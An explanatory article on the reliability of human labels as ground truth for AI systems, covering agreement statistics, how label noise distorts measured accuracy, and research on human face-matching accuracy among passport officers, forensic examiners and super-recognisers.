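# How reliable human labels are as ground truth for training and testing AI systems

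## Human labels and how their reliability is measured

Annotation is attaching a label, grade or preference to an item so that it can be used to train or test an AI system. An annotator may mark an email as spam, outline a tumour on a scan, decide whether two photographs show the same person, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers collect thousands and sometimes millions of these judgements from crowd workers, specialists and their own staff, and usually treat them as correct. A label treated as correct is a reference label, also called the ground truth or gold standard.

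In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) trace the phrase "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement made at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of data gathered from far away. In machine learning, the reference labels called ground truth are very often interpretations too, such as a person's judgment of what a picture shows. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction. They point out that people also choose what to observe, which categories to offer and whom to ask, and that other choices would have produced a different ground truth. Even if one accepts all of this, one can still ask how often the people who supply labels get them wrong by the standard the task sets.

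Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, lists fatigue and uneven expertise, attention and motivation as reasons people mislabel data. Su also points out that labels can come from a sensor, a laboratory test or another classifier, each of which can fail in its own way.

### Where a label stands in for the truth

Labels are most familiar as training targets. In supervised learning, a developer gives a model many labeled items, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure does not distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. If the annotators labeled ironic praise as sincere, a model that matches their labels perfectly will make the same mistake.

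Labels also serve as the answer key for testing a system. The developer holds some labelled items back from training, runs the finished system on them, and publishes the share of its outputs that match the labels as its accuracy. A wrong label in the key doesn't change the system, but it can make the published accuracy wrong. Su deals with testing before training, with good reason, because there is little point in training a classifier that nobody can evaluate.

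Chat models brought a third use for human labels. A request for a condolence letter has no single right answer, so developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, a method called preference comparison. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and they train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The human judgements therefore affect the chat model only indirectly, and often there is no outside fact to check them against. The choice of annotators also matters. According to Högberg and colleagues, the team that tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors warned that the contractors did not represent the people who would use the system.

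Developers commonly split a single labelled collection into a training set and a test set, so one labelling effort often covers two of these uses. The system then learns the annotators' habits and is scored against labels from the same annotators.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is how consistently repeated labelling gives the same result, whether the same person or someone else repeats it. Validity is how well a label captures what it is meant to capture. Five annotators sorting music reviews into positive and negative might all mark "that solo was sick" as negative because none of them knows it is a compliment, in which case they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) similarly note that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and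 both be mistaken.

A definition can cause the same problem as a shared misreading. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same ground without it. Anyone can apply that rule consistently, but it excludes a crater that formed last year in a spot nobody had photographed before. The label therefore depends on when the ground was photographed as well as on the crater's age.

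The dependence does run the other way. If annotators keep contradicting one another on a factual question, at least some of them are wrong, or else the categories do not fit the material. So Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, and never as a substitute for it. (On matters such as offensiveness, people may disagree without anyone having made a mistake.)

Combining labels from several annotators reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel. If annotators answer yes/no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then a majority vote, which takes the most common label as the reference label, is right 97.2% of the time with three annotators and 99.1% with five. Systematic errors don't cancel because they lean the same way across annotators. If the 10% of mistakes are all sarcastic sentences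 that everybody misreads, a majority vote is right 90% of the time regardless of the number of annotators.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a finer division from psychological testing. They treat each label as a measurement that combines a true value with an error, and they split the error into three parts:

- **Item difficulty.** Some items are hard for everybody. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage does the talking.
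- **Stable tendencies of the annotator.** In one of their invented examples, a person without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D and fractures, and rejects it again on the second occasion.
- **Momentary noise.** A tired or distracted annotator gives an answer that the same person would not give tomorrow.

Only momentary noise is random error in the textbook sense. Individual tendencies cancel out in a group whose members lean different ways, but not in one whose members share a background. Difficult items may lead everyone to the same wrong answer. The vitamin D example also shows why asking the same person twice is a weak check, since the annotator who rejected the claim both times was consistent.

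Random label errors can also cancel out in training. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example with eight possible items, where each label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With eight training samples, one per item, a classifier that fits every label copies the mistakes and is right on only 75% of items. With 32 samples, labels for the same item contradict each other, and the best fit follows the more common one. In the example, the classifier then matches only 75% of its training labels but is right on every item. More data helps here because the errors have no pattern. If labelers shared a misreading, more data would only repeat it.

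### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually don't know the true labels, so they measure whether annotators agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. But some of that agreement can happen by chance. Two people who choose between two labels by flipping coins will agree on half the items on average. If each instead gives one of the labels to a random 5% of items, they will agree on 90.5% on average.

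Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write A<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and A<sub>e</sub> for the agreement to expect by chance, if each annotator kept the same overall rate for each label but assigned the labels blindly. Then

κ = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached by the most they could have reached. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

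Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and flag the abusive ones. Each flags 10, and 5 of these are the same comments.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 comments: both flag 5 and both pass 85. Each annotator flags 10% of the comments, so by chance both would flag a comment 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

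The two figures differ so much because 85 of the 90 agreements are on comments that neither annotator flagged. B flagged only half of the comments that A flagged. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to this share. If both annotators had split the comments evenly between the two labels and still agreed on 90% of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8.

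When nearly all of the material belongs to one category, annotators can label almost every item correctly and still have a low kappa. If most comments are acceptable, calling every comment "fine" is usually correct, so the low kappa reflects disagreement about the rare cases. For a system meant to find abusive comments, that disagreement seems more useful to know about than the share of labels that are correct.

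Kappa in its basic form covers two annotators who both label every item, and it treats all disagreements equally. Krippendorff's alpha handles many annotators and missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can weight disagreements differently, so that confusing "accept" with "reject" counts more than confusing two kinds of question.

Fields differ on how much agreement is enough. Computational linguists long treated a coefficient of 0.8 as good and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable, following a rule of thumb from content analysis. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, on which 0.44 counts as "moderate". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". They also stress that annotators must work independently, a condition that is easy to break. Annotators who discuss the hard items first will agree more, but their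 agreement no longer measures whether other people could reproduce the labels. Discussion should wait until adjudication, when the annotators or another expert settle the disagreements.

Even a respectable kappa does not establish that the final key is reliable. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) shows this with a simple model in which annotators always agree on easy items and choose between two labels at random on hard ones. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, agree on 900 and use both labels equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.8. If the 900 agreed items become the key, as is common, about 100 of them probably have labels that matched by chance, because random labels match about as often as they differ and the annotators differed on 100 items. That is 11% of the key, and up to 13.8% at 95% confidence.

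Suppose instead that five annotators label 1,000 items and agree unanimously on 660. Kappa is only about 0.64, but the model treats labels on hard items as coin flips, and five coin flips rarely all match. It therefore estimates that no more than 5% of the 660 labels are noise, so this set is cleaner than the one in the previous example despite its lower kappa. The model's developers acknowledge that it is crude, since real items come in more than two grades of difficulty. It also leaves out cases where all the annotators misread an item in the same way, which unanimous agreement can't rule out.

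### What a faulty key does to a score

Take a test of yes/no questions. Let *a* be the system's true accuracy and *r* the share of the key's answers that are right, and assume that the system's mistakes and the key's mistakes fall independently. The system's answer matches the key in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability *a·r*, or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), because with only two possible answers two wrong ones must coincide. So

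measured accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

With a key that is 95% right, the results look like this:

| System | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 86.0% |
| Independent errors | 98% | 93.2% |
| No errors | 100% | 95.0% |
| Repeats every mistake in the key and makes no others | 95% | 100% |

While independence holds, a perfect system scores 95% and real differences between systems shrink by a tenth, but their ranking stays the same, apart from chance variation in a finite test. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of categories, the perfect classifier scores 1 minus the error rate and nothing scores higher, provided that errors in the key depend only on an item's true category and the right label is still the most common one within each category. Anyone who knows *r* can also solve the formula for *a*, which is one starting point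 for methods that correct for label error. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) makes the same two assumptions, independence and a known error rate, and calculates how many imperfectly labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item. For realistic error rates, the number can be surprisingly low.

In the last row of the table, a system that repeats the annotators' mistakes can score 100%, five points above a system that makes no mistakes, so anyone choosing by score would choose the worse system.

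The system's errors and the label errors are often not independent. A blurred photograph is hard for both the annotator and the software, and a system trained on one part of a collection may have picked up the habits of the people who labelled the other part. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates measured error to true error through the covariance between a model's accuracy and the rate of label noise, and warns that the two cannot generally be expected to be independent. For yes/no labels, the correction is to add twice the covariance between "the system is right" and "the key is right" to the formula. For the system that copies the key, the formula alone gives 90.5%, and the covariance term adds 9.5 points, bringing measured accuracy to 100%. Something similar seems to happen in practice. The best reported score on the document-sorting test RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, although *Data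 Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong.

If a system's errors aren't independent of the key's errors, its score leaves a much wider range of possible true accuracies. Lam and Stork derive upper and lower bounds for this case, and simple counting gives these bounds for yes/no labels. Suppose a system scores 93.2% against a key that is 95% right. Its true accuracy is 98.2% if it is right wherever the key is wrong, but 88.2% if it repeats every mistake in the key.

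In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used artificial data to show that the type of labelling error determines whether a model's score against flawed labels is too low or too high. They generated items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to simulate a human annotator's errors, trained a small neural network on the corrupted labels, and scored it against both sets. When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network scored lower against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. When the annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower values of kappa its score against the corrupted labels was too high. Where the features were only weakly related to the true label, this inflation could occur even with kappa above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta advise spending less effort on measuring the amount of disagreement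 and more on looking for patterns in it. This seems right, though inspecting disagreement won't reveal errors that all annotators share.

Noise in the answer key also makes systems harder to compare. In the 900-item key from two annotators, up to 125 items may have labels that are effectively random. Using a deliberately loose bound, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two equally good systems could differ by as many as 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, through luck alone. The usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 percentage points, which is still larger than many published improvements.

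### Sensitivity and response criterion

Researchers sometimes know the right answers, for instance when the photographs in a face-matching test come from people whose identity is on record. They can then measure each annotator's accuracy, but a single percentage combines two things. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an annotator tells two kinds of item apart, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. The response criterion is that leaning, and it determines which answer the annotator gives when unsure.

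Suppose two judges each see 100 matched pairs of photographs (the same person twice) and 100 mismatched pairs (two different people). Anna answers "same person" for 90 of the matched pairs and, wrongly, for 30 of the mismatched ones. Ben answers "same person" for 70 of the matched pairs and 10 of the mismatched ones. Both are right 160 times out of 200. They also have the same sensitivity, or d′, which is the difference between a judge's two "same" rates after each is converted into a distance along a bell curve. It is about 1.8 for both. They differ only in criterion, meaning the answer they lean towards when unsure, which is "same" for Anna and "different" for Ben. A judge who answered "same" for 90 matched pairs and only 10 mismatched ones would be better at telling faces apart, with a d′ of about 2.6.

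The difference matters once the mix of items changes. At a border where 990 of every 1,000 travellers carry their own passport, Anna would be right about 90% of the time and Ben about 70%, although neither has become better or worse at comparing faces. Anna would also accept three of the ten impostors, and Ben would accept one. If a whole group of annotators shares Anna's criterion, their majority vote will still be biased towards "same", and so will a system trained on their labels.

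## Matching unfamiliar faces by eye

Face matching means deciding whether two images show the same person, or whether a person matches a photograph. Passport officers and bank tellers do this at work, as do annotators who sort photographs by identity. Most people expect to be good at it because they are so good at recognising faces they know. They can recognise a relative in an old, blurred photo because they have seen that face in many conditions and learned how it varies. With two pictures of a stranger, they have only the pictures to go on, and must work out whether the differences come from the camera, a haircut or ageing, or whether the pictures show two different people. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, put the average person's error rate on such tasks at 20 to 30%, compared with 50% for guessing.

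Face matching is also a good test of how well people label things, because researchers know who is in each photograph. They took the photographs themselves or got them from someone who recorded who was in them, so they can count both false matches and missed matches without relying on agreement between annotators.

### Passport officers in Sydney

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office whose main job was to assess passport applicants. They had done this work for more than eight and a half years on average. All but three had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces one part at a time.

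In the first test, 30 officers sat at their own desks while students came by as applicants. For each student, a laptop showed the officer a photograph for ten seconds, either of the student, taken a few days earlier, or of someone who looked similar. The students didn't know which photograph had come up, so they couldn't give the answer away. The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

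These conditions were easier than real ones. The valid photographs were only days old, while a passport photograph may be years old. White and colleagues also had to pick each false photograph from about 17 students of the same sex, who varied widely in appearance, whereas a real impostor can look for a document whose owner resembles him. Each officer judged only about 27 applicants, so individual scores are imprecise, but the group figures are based on roughly 800 judgements.

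Two years later the researchers ran another test, using only photographs. They asked the original students for a new picture and a scan of their current official ID, and 21 sent both. Then 27 officers and a comparison group of 38 university students each judged 84 pairs, with no time limit. Each pair combined a new picture with either a two-year-old one or an official ID photograph. The officers took much longer to decide but were no more accurate overall. They were slightly more accurate in one of the four conditions, where a new picture and an official ID showed the same person.

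The bias also reversed in this second test. Officers and students together were right on 89.4% of the mismatched pairs but only 70.9% of the matched ones, so they leaned towards "different", whereas the officers in the live test had leaned towards "same". White and colleagues suggest that as a photograph ages, it looks less like its owner but no more like anybody else. Sensitivity was lower too, with a d′ of about 1.8 compared with 2.6 in the live test, if each set of averages is treated as coming from one judge. Correcting the second test's labels for the officers' bias in the first would have made them worse.

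The third test was the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs of face photos taken minutes apart with different cameras. Thirty officers averaged 79.2% correct, compared with a norm of 81.3% from 194 members of the public. The difference could be due to chance.

Officers with longer service did no better in any of the three tests. White and colleagues attribute this to how rarely passport officers get feedback. An officer who accepts an impostor will probably never hear about it, and so has little chance to learn from the mistake. Feedback is also rare in most annotation work, so years of labelling are weak evidence that a person labels well.

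Accuracy did vary between individual officers. Some made no errors, and a good number scored below 70%. People also score similarly when they retake the same matching test, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them, which they rate above training. The feature-by-feature course had no visible benefit, and practice with feedback has produced only modest gains.

Some professionals match unfamiliar faces better than novices do. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviews 29 published comparisons of the two, of which 17 found a significant difference and 12 did not. The groups that consistently outperformed novices were forensic facial examiners and police officers with exceptional face ability. The kind of expertise therefore matters a good deal, and having a job that involves checking faces is little evidence of skill at matching them.

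### Forensic examiners, students and the gain from averaging

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave five groups of people the same 20 pairs of face photographs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. Facial examiners compare faces slowly, document their comparisons in writing, and may testify in court. Facial reviewers are trained to make quicker comparisons that generate leads. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability and, usually, no training. Fingerprint examiners were a control group with forensic habits but no expertise in faces, and undergraduates represented the general public.

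Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from +3 (the observations strongly support that it is the same person) to −3 (strongly support that it is not). Phillips and colleagues calculated each participant's AUC, the chance that they rated a randomly chosen matched pair above a randomly chosen mismatched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The test had twelve matched and eight mismatched pairs, which make 96 such comparisons. The median examiner's ratings put about 89 of them in the right order, and the median student's about 65.

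| Group | People | Median AUC | Share above the 95th percentile of students | Median AUC after averaging ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 1.0 with four people |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 0.98 with ten |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5% by definition | 0.88 with ten |

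The comparison with students somewhat overstates the examiners' advantage, because students did the test in one sitting while everyone else had three months and could use whatever tools they liked. But fingerprint examiners had the same three months and still scored well below the facial examiners, so time alone can't explain the gap. Some mixture of training, selection and motivation must explain the rest, and this design can't separate them. The differences among the three specialist groups were not statistically significant.

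Scores varied widely within each group. Every specialist group, including the examiners, had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one who made no errors. A developer who hires an examiner to label faces is therefore more likely to get a good judge, but the credential doesn't guarantee it.

Averaging several people's ratings made them much more accurate. Phillips and colleagues drew people at random from a group, averaged their ratings for each pair, and computed the AUC of the averages. The median AUC reached 1.0 with four examiners and 0.88 with ten students, which is still below the score of a typical examiner working alone.

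The students' combined judgments may have been no more accurate partly because of how Phillips and colleagues chose the pairs. For 12 of the 20, they started from photographs that had produced the most errors among the best-scoring quarter of students in earlier experiments. Such a set contains many pairs that mislead untrained people in the same direction, which averaging can't correct. Ten students might do better on an ordinary mix of photographs. Another possibility is that students extract so little information from hard pairs that ten opinions aren't enough. The published medians don't show which explanation is right.

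An AUC of 1.0 means that every matched pair received a higher average rating than every mismatched pair. It doesn't guarantee perfect labels, because someone still has to choose the rating at which a pair counts as "same", and a badly chosen threshold would mislabel some pairs. The test also had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score is compatible with a modest error rate on a longer test.

Phillips and colleagues ran four face recognition networks on the same pairs. The one from 2015 scored 0.68, level with the students, and the better of the two from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner. The software overtook most human judges within those two years, but these scores can't be read as the accuracy of the systems in use today.

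Members of even the best group disagreed with each other more than the group's accuracy might suggest. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, used the same data to compute a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements on the scale more heavily than small ones. It averaged 0.48 across all possible pairs of examiners and 0.26 across pairs of super-recognisers. By the rule of thumb they use, the first is fair and the second is low. Some of this disagreement is about the scale rather than the faces. If one examiner answers +1 and another answers +3 for a matched pair, both are right, but the difference lowers kappa. The figure therefore understates how often two examiners would give the same yes/no label, and judging these groups by agreement alone would underrate their accuracy.

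### Super-recognisers

Police forces have begun to look for super-recognisers among their own staff. UNSW's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks* describes one such search. Researchers gave online face tests to 1,600 members of the New South Wales Police and identified 38 exceptional performers.

Super-recognisers as a group are better than average at matching unfamiliar faces. Towler and colleagues gave 37 of them a proficiency test of 20 difficult comparisons that European forensic institutes use to check their own practitioners. Novices, most of them London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces, averaged an AUC of 76.2%. The super-recognisers averaged 88.0% and individual forensic examiners 91.0%, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. Forensic laboratories answering as teams, with about three members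 on average, reached 97.4%. Towler and colleagues got similar accuracy by averaging the separate answers of two or three experts, so teamwork itself may add little beyond the averaging, though they don't know how the laboratories reached their joint answers.

Super-recognisers reach this level of accuracy quickly, while examiners need more time. In a separate test, seven super-recognisers did much better than students with a two-second limit, while examiners did no better than students until they had 30 seconds. On the proficiency test, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on average and super-recognisers 1.1. If the two groups really are equally accurate, super-recognisers' labels are far cheaper, but the kind of mistakes they make when confident is a drawback.

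Super-recognisers' advantage is also not uniform. In *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures*, Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) showed 200 pairs of faces, for 1.6 seconds each, to 32 super-recognisers and 32 people of typical ability. The super-recognisers were right on 82% of pairs and the comparison group on 75%. Three super-recognisers scored at or below the comparison group's average. The highest sensitivity (d′) belonged to someone in the comparison group, even though the researchers had replaced three candidates for that group whose face memory was suspiciously good.

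Results for super-recognisers depend on how a study defines them. Phillips and colleagues accepted people who had passed a single test of face recognition or who already worked as super-recognisers. Stantić and colleagues required very high scores on at least two of three tests, and Towler and colleagues recruited most of theirs by requiring very high scores on all three. The median of 0.83 in the 2018 comparison therefore comes from 13 people chosen by a fairly loose standard, and a stricter one might have given a higher figure. Several of these standards also rely heavily on tests of face memory, but White and colleagues note that memory for faces predicts matching only weakly.

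The largest study with real police material, *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026), analysed the 270 Berlin police officers, out of nearly 18,000 invited, who completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from authentic police images. Of these, 68 met the laboratory standard for super-recognisers. As a group, they did better than the other officers on all five police tests, and their advantage was small to moderate on some and large on the hardest. For individuals, results on the two kinds of test matched much less closely. When Ramon and Vowels trained a program to predict from the police tests whether an officer had met the laboratory standard, its accuracy was 65% (balanced for the different sizes of the two groups), where guessing would give 50%. Several officers who had missed the laboratory standard excelled on the police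 images.

Two things weaken the study slightly. The officers were volunteers who completed eight tests, and a quarter of them met the standard, far more than in the general public. Ramon also co-developed the police tests and advises the Berlin Police, so she has a stake in the tests' value. Still, the result fits other findings. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, cite an earlier study by Bate and colleagues of 30 police officers whom a previous screening had classed as super-recognisers. Only three were consistently better on three difficult matching tests. When hiring face annotators, it seems sensible to test them on the images they will label and to give less weight to whether they are classed as super-recognisers.

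### Rare mismatches

In the Sydney tests, half of the photographs were mismatches. Mismatches are much rarer at a real border or in a mostly clean collection of photographs, and that rarity changes how people judge.

When impostors are rare, most "different" verdicts can be wrong even if officers judge most travellers correctly. Suppose officers had the same error rates as in the live test at a border where 10 of every 1,000 travellers carry someone else's passport. They would catch 8 or 9 of the impostors and wrongly stop about 59 of the 990 honest travellers, so about seven in eight of their "different" verdicts would be mistakes.

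People's error rates depend on how common mismatches are. Medical Xpress' *Study shows face matching for passports and IDs incredibly fallible* (2014) reports on experiments by Papesh and Goldinger in which each participant judged more than 200 pairs of faces. Participants missed about 20% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and more than 40% when only one pair in ten was. The higher miss rate persisted despite several attempts to make participants slow down and catch their errors.

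The most likely explanation is a shift in response criterion. A person who has seen forty matched pairs in a row comes to expect another and starts to explain away differences that would have looked suspicious earlier. When matched pairs are rare, people wrongly reject more of them. This is hard to explain by boredom or haste alone, which should affect accuracy in the same way whichever kind of pair is rare. Professional ID screeners show the same pattern. Telling people after each answer whether they were right can make the effect worse, presumably because the feedback shows them how rare mismatches are.

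When annotators recheck a collection of photographs that has already been cleaned, only a small share of the identity labels are still wrong. The annotators will probably miss a larger share of these mismatches than they would in a balanced test set, so their accuracy on a balanced qualification test would overstate how well they do on the recheck. Because they all see the same mix of photographs, they will tend to shift their criterion for a match in the same direction, and a majority vote won't undo that.

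### Faces from other ethnic groups

People are also worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups other than their own. Psychologists call this own-race bias, or the own-ethnicity effect, and more than a hundred studies have replicated it, most of them with Black and White Americans. It appears when people compare two faces seen moments apart as well as in longer memory tests, so it comes at least partly from how people first perceive a face. But members of a minority sometimes recognise majority faces as well as those of their own group.

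Practice partly explains why people recognise faces from their own ethnic group better, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. Across studies, people's reported contact with another group accounts for only 1 to 2% of the variation in how well they recognise its members. The ethnic make-up of the area where people live predicts the effect better. A questionnaire about friends and colleagues would therefore be a poor way to choose annotators for a varied set of faces.

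Curley and colleagues note that even super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, may be less effective with faces from another ethnic background. Phillips and colleagues say future tests should include faces from diverse demographic groups, so we can't tell from their averages how well a panel of examiners would do on such faces.

Own-race bias matters for reference labels because annotators who all come from one group will find the same faces hard, so their errors will be concentrated in the same part of the collection. Overall accuracy can look fine while the labels for one group of people are much worse than the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for each group of faces would reveal this, if there is a record of who the people really are.

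### Other people's opinions

Curley and colleagues tested how hearing someone else's verdict first affects people's face-matching decisions. They showed 195 people short clips of a man walking down a corridor, in the style of security footage. After each clip, they told participants that a super-recogniser had judged the next photograph a match, had judged it not a match, or had not seen it. Participants then saw the photograph and decided whether it showed the man in the clip.

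When the photograph showed him, participants were right 82% of the time with no verdict, 84% with a correct one and 76% with a wrong one. When it showed someone else, the figures were 79%, 83% and 76%. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, but a wrong verdict clearly lowered accuracy when the photograph showed him, and a correct one clearly raised it when the photograph showed someone else. Participants' confidence also shifted slightly with the verdict.

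Differences of six or seven points are not very large, and most participants ignored a wrong hint most of the time. But an effect of this size means that annotators' labels won't be independent if they can see a respected colleague's label first, because some will repeat the colleague's mistakes. Curley and colleagues also cite experiments in which made-up answers from face recognition software similarly influenced people comparing two photographs.

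They found no sign that skill with faces protects against this. Across the ordinary range of ability, people with better memory for faces were swayed about as much as others. The evidence on super-recognisers is thin, because only one of the 195 participants scored at that level. One remedy they discuss is linear sequential unmasking, which comes from forensic science. The examiner first writes down the distinctive features of the evidence without seeing the suspect, then looks at the reference photograph and records any change of mind.

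Strictly speaking, the experiment tested memory, since the clip was gone by the time the photograph appeared. Eyewitness identification also relies on memory, because a witness compares a face in front of them with one they saw perhaps weeks before and perhaps for a few seconds. Curley and colleagues give an estimate that 68% of false incarcerations involve mistaken eyewitness identification. Because that figure covers only cases that had already gone wrong, it doesn't measure how often witnesses are mistaken, or how often annotators err with both pictures on the screen. But matching faces is still difficult when it doesn't depend on memory. In an experiment by Davis and Valentine that Curley and colleagues describe, people compared security footage with a suspect who was in the room with them. They missed the match in 22% of cases and matched the wrong person in 17%.

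### How well people know their own accuracy

People know to some extent when they are wrong. If they always knew, a 20% error rate would be much less of a problem, because they could mark the doubtful pairs for someone else to check.

People's general beliefs about their own ability are the least useful guide to how well they match faces. White and colleagues say participants in these experiments are often surprised by how hard the task is, and suspect that passport officers don't realise it either. In *Passport staff miss one in seven fake ID checks*, an article in The Conversation about the Sydney study, the researchers suggest that people recognise friends and family so easily that they believe they are good at matching strangers too. If so, nearly everyone would be over-optimistic, since nearly everyone is good with familiar faces. According to research that Hahn and colleagues summarise,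 super-recognisers judge their own ability more accurately than the general population does, but still only moderately well at best.

Confidence in a particular answer is more informative. In an experiment by Curley and colleagues, whose participants were mostly ordinary people, those who were more confident were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.35 when the photograph showed the right man and 0.27 when it didn't. Confidence accounted for only about 13% and 7% of the variation in accuracy between people, so it is a weak guide to whom to believe.

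Specialists show a similar pattern. Hahn and colleagues compared each person's average confidence over the 20 pairs of the 2018 test with that person's AUC. The rank correlation was 0.29 for examiners, which means that the more confident of two randomly chosen examiners is the more accurate about 65% of the time. For super-recognisers it was 0.54, or about 77% of the time, though with 13 people that estimate is very uncertain. People who found the test harder also tended to do worse on it.

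These correlations compare one person with another, but a developer who wants to find the wrong labels needs to know whether a given annotator's mistakes fall among that annotator's hesitant answers. Towler and colleagues found that examiners and super-recognisers differed in this respect on the European proficiency test. Most of the examiners' errors lay near the middle of the scale, which indicates low confidence. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" on 9.1% of comparisons, and did so more often on those that super-recognisers tended to get wrong. Super-recognisers almost never gave that answer, and 31.8% of their errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person, a mistake that no examiner made.

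Examiners sometimes make confident errors. In the test by Phillips and colleagues, they gave the top "same person" rating to 0.9% of the mismatched pairs (about four judgements out of 456) and the strongest "different" rating to 1.8% of the matched pairs. Students made confident errors far more often. Forensic professionals of all kinds, including fingerprint examiners, used the ends of the scale less than super-recognisers and students did, so part of their advantage seems to be a habit of caution. It is unclear whether training creates that habit or forensic work attracts cautious people. Working for the police apparently doesn't guarantee caution, since the police super-recognisers in the study by Towler and colleagues leaned towards "same person" more strongly than the civilian ones.

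Studies disagree about which way super-recognisers tend to err. Towler and colleagues measured a strong bias towards answering "same". Stantić and colleagues found no difference in response bias between super-recognisers and ordinary people. In the 2018 test, super-recognisers' confident errors leaned towards "different". They were about as likely as examiners to declare two different people the same, but more likely to declare one person to be two. The groups were small, their members had qualified in different ways, and the photographs differed. The choice of images may explain much of the disagreement, given that the Sydney results changed direction between live applicants and old photographs. A developer would have to measure the bias separately for each group of annotators and each kind of photograph.

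To save money on checking, it is common to send only low-confidence labels to a second annotator, but this misses errors the first annotator was sure about. It would catch most of the mistakes examiners make, but with the super-recognisers in the study by Towler and colleagues, it would have missed at least 32% of the errors, all of them false matches.

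## Reviewing and labelling faces for recognition software

Having a second person check a label works best when that person is at least as good at the task as the person or software that produced the label. With face recognition software, this is often no longer true. The best systems match clear photographs of strangers more accurately than most people can, but border agencies and police forces still have staff make the final decision on the matches the software reports. Researchers usually measure the software's accuracy against identity labels that people supplied, and count any disagreement with them as the software's error.

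The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists to get a similarity score, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches (two people taken for one) but more missed matches (one person taken for two). *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while falsely matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, at least on the kind of photographs governments use. Untrained people make far more mistakes. If a reviewer's answer always replaced the software's, overall accuracy would drop to the reviewer's, so review helps only if reviewers overrule the software mainly when it is wrong.

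### Catching the software's false matches

Edakoth and colleagues tested how many of the software's remaining false matches people can catch. They ran four commercial systems on portraits of 2,087 people. For each system, they found the thresholds at which it would falsely match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pairs of different people. They took the highest-scoring mismatched pairs from each band between neighbouring thresholds. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs, nine mismatched and three matched, without knowing what the software had decided.

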